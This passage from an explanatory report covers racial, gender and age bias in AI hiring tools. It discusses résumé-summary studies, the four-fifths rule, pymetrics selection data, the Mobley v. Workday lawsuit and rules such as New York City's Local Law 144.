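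$$\tau^2=\operatorname{Var}(d_j)-\operatorname{mean}(s_j^2).$$

Suppose the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.30 points and each has a standard error of 0.25. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.09 − 0.0625, or 0.0275, and $\tau$ is about 0.17 points. Even with an average gap of zero, a typical occupation would have a real gap of that size in one direction or the other.

Researchers can also plot the gaps against the share of women in each occupation and report the slope. This tests for the Bocconi pattern once instead of 98 times. The slope would miss gaps that vary with something else, such as pay, which is a reason to publish $\tau$ as well.

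### Rare changes in résumé summaries

Gaps can also cancel out within a single occupation if a name helps one applicant and hurts another. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of instability when models summarised résumés for someone else to evaluate.

The researchers built 1,073 résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of occupations and matched them with real job advertisements. They gave each résumé eight names, one for a man and one for a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models produced 982,656 summaries. Each summary was supposed to have three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth that judged how well the applicant suited the job.

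On average, the names made almost no difference. The largest difference in length between any two groups was 0.71 tokens, in summaries of about 100 tokens. The largest difference in positive tone was less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual content also stayed mostly the same. The judgments varied more, mainly in a small number of extreme cases and especially with the open models.

These changes can affect a decision even if the next reader never sees the name. The models had instructions to use neutral pronouns, and 99.6 percent of the summaries left out the applicant's first name. But the models had already read the name, so it could still influence their wording even when the summary left it out. If a model called someone an excellent fit under one name and a relevant candidate under another, a recruiter who saw only the summary could not tell.

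Nghiem and colleagues tested the next step by having a language model make simulated hiring decisions. They found that the evaluative summaries turned a consistent disadvantage for particular groups into what they call symmetric instability, in which a name can change the decision but no group consistently gains. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-oss-120b, whose answers often changed with the name even though its callback gap was close to zero.

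Some differences between summaries could be random, so Nghiem and colleagues also ran each résumé twice under the same name. They compared the words in the summaries with the Jaccard index and calculated

$$\Delta=J_{\text{different names}}-J_{\text{same name}}.$$

If two summaries share 95 percent of their words when the name stays the same and 92 percent when it changes, $\Delta$ is −0.03. The actual values were small but negative for all four models, so a new name changed the wording more than a rerun with the same name did.

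That comparison doesn't show that race or gender caused the difference. The models always picked the most likely next token, so rerunning the same prompt should change very little, while almost any edit to it might change the wording. A stricter baseline would replace one White woman's name with another's, as Seshadri and colleagues did for rankings.

Because the largest changes are rare, a study of summaries should report both the average change and the size of the changes in the most affected 5 percent and 1 percent of résumés. It should also report how many final decisions changed in each direction and, for comparison, how many changed when the new name came from the same group.

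## Deployed hiring software, selection rates and the law

Name-swap tests compare applications that differ only in the name, but real applicants also differ in experience, education and skills. A system can therefore score the test applications alike and still select groups of real applicants at very different rates. It can also score the test applications differently and select those groups at similar rates.

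US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and an applicant who sues on this ground has to show intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. A name-swap test can show that a name caused a difference but not that anyone intended it, so it doesn't fully answer either legal question.

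### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, $s_g/s_{\max}$, where $s_g$ is one group's selection rate and $s_{\max}$ is the highest rate of any group. Federal guidelines published in 1978 set the warning level at 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires the selection practice.

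A ratio can also be low by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a ratio below 0.8 only if the difference is also statistically significant. With $n_g$ and $n_{\max}$ applicants in the two groups and a combined selection rate of $\hat p$, they calculate

$$z=\frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\max}}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

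and require a value of at least 1.96. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, but $z$ is only 0.9. If it interviews 60 percent of 10,000 White applicants and 57 percent of 10,000 Black applicants, $z$ is 4.3, but the ratio is 0.95. Neither case meets both conditions.

Two hypothetical systems show how the ratio and the name-swap test can give conflicting results. Each receives applications from 200 White and 200 Black candidates. The first ignores names and interviews everyone with a degree from a list of selective universities. The second scores skills but deducts a point for a Black name. Its Black applicants happen to be stronger than its White applicants, and 100 of the Black applicants would get an interview without the deduction.

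| System | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Impact ratio | Black applicants who would gain an interview under a White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University list | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Deduction for Black names | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 20 |

The university list passes the name-swap test and fails the four-fifths rule, with a $z$ of 3.4. The system with the deduction selects at equal rates across groups, but 20 people lose an interview because of their names.

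### Unequal selection without names

Language models can produce low impact ratios on real applications even when they don't see applicants' names. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the hiring software company Eightfold compared nine general language models with its own product, Match Score, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 applications before scoring them. Eight of the nine language models still had a racial impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one group, while the lowest ratio for Match Score was 0.957.

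The low ratios mostly involve groups other than those that American name audits compare. GPT-4o selected 59.3 percent of Native American applicants and 76.6 percent of Asian applicants, a ratio of 0.774. The margin of error is 0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. The model selected 65.9 percent of Black applicants and 68.5 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.96. Some of these differences may also reflect applicants' qualifications, which the ratio doesn't account for.

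Eightfold counted an application as selected if its score was at or above the model's median. GPT-4o selected about two-thirds of applicants by this rule, and Llama 4 Maverick selected a little over half. Stricter selection tends to lower the ratio, so the models' ratios are not fully comparable.

Match Score was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.85, while no language model exceeded 0.77. But Eightfold measured accuracy by whether each candidate got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they made those decisions, its AUC partly reflects its influence on them.

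### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied decisions by pymetrics, a company that sells job assessments. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a statistical model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. The tool is not a language model and does not read résumés, so the results don't show how a name or a university affects a language model's scores. They do show how an average can hide unequal selection in software that large employers use.

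The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The last column of the table gives the share of positions where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
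|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics had found in its earlier analysis. When positions are analyzed separately, Black applicants faced adverse impact in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and Asian applicants in 47 of 883. Grouping positions by occupation still hides most of these cases. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

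The affected positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black candidates and 14.7 percent of those from Asian candidates. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes these figures as shares of applicants, but the share of people who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.7 percent of Black applicants and 18.5 percent of Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have passed.

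Chance alone pushes impact ratios below 1, but it can't explain the pattern across groups. Hispanic applicants were the smallest of the four groups, so their rates should vary most by chance, yet they faced adverse impact in fewer than 1 percent of positions.

The 82 positions are not a count of legal violations. Only 16 percent of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predict performance. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, the owner of pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

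The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The gaps may have remained because the people who apply for a particular job differ from the people the company tested the model on. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's general test and has to check the model's results for its own applicants.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may be turned down by all of them. Among people who applied through pymetrics, 10 percent of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently turned down applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent.

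Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and uses them for every application in that time. The company also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get the same score from both.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which repeated rejection was no more common than independent decisions would produce, and they suggest that reliance on a single vendor may explain the difference. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real candidates differ in strength, so even employers who never share software would reject some of them repeatedly.

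The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But in simulated applications to related jobs, people needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

If many employers use the same language model, it could likewise penalise applicants from the same university at all of them. The pymetrics data can't show whether this happens.

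### Do recruiters correct the software?

Vendors often point out that a person makes the final decision, which protects applicants only if that person notices and rejects bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, choosing its candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

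The 90 percent figure is a maximum, not an average. The researchers also set the level of bias, so the experiment measures how people respond to biased advice, not how biased real models are. Still, it suggests that a recruiter who would choose fairly without a model may not do so with a biased one.

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could still default to its advice, even when it was inconsistent. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which people with fewer applications to review shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of the software's ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time. They think it unlikely, though, that anyone looks further at a candidate the software has not recommended when a position has thousands of applications.

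### *Mobley v. Workday*

A central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit about hiring software, is how much responsibility a vendor bears. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m.

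In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program performs that task.

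Lin used a hypothetical about universities to explain why it matters whether the law covers agents. A vendor could knowingly sell a tool that screens out everyone from historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing. If the law did not cover agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation in 1995. Lin found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from these details. Workday told Fortune (2025) that it does not train its tools to use or identify protected characteristics. That doesn't rule out an effect, since a college's name can change a model's score without the model classifying the applicant by race.

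In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims under California's anti-discrimination law can also proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

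On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives their figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's software, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, a hundred rejections in a row would be unusual for any one applicant, but among millions of applicants it would happen to many people even without discrimination.

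Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which are mainly about missing evidence. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data don't include it. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing selection rates between those two sets of employers could be informative, but the plaintiffs' accounts of their own rejections don't provide them.

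The plaintiffs have struggled to get better data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday also doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. The plaintiffs have to seek it from the employers.

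Lin will hear both sides' requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### What the rules require

Of the main rules on hiring software, only New York City's requires employers to have selection rates calculated regularly. None requires a test of whether swapping the name on a résumé changes its score, or of whether the candidate's university affects it.

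Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race and sex but does not prescribe a test. Unequal selection rates can support a claim, as in Mobley's case, and an applicant's university can matter if it contributes to the difference. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies away from disparate-impact cases, but it did not repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

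New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited within the year before they use it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a larger gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If only the top tenth of applicants get an interview, the shares are about 11.9 and 8.4 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

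Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from several employers. This kind of averaging hid the gaps at pymetrics. They also cite research showing that employers can avoid the law by deciding that it doesn't cover their tools. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found weak enforcement.

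Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in hiring since January 2026. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits, but has no similar rule about which university an applicant attended. In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, but let employers choose the test.

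The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for possible biases and make human oversight possible, but the Act does not specify an impact ratio or a name-swap test. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may no longer hold.
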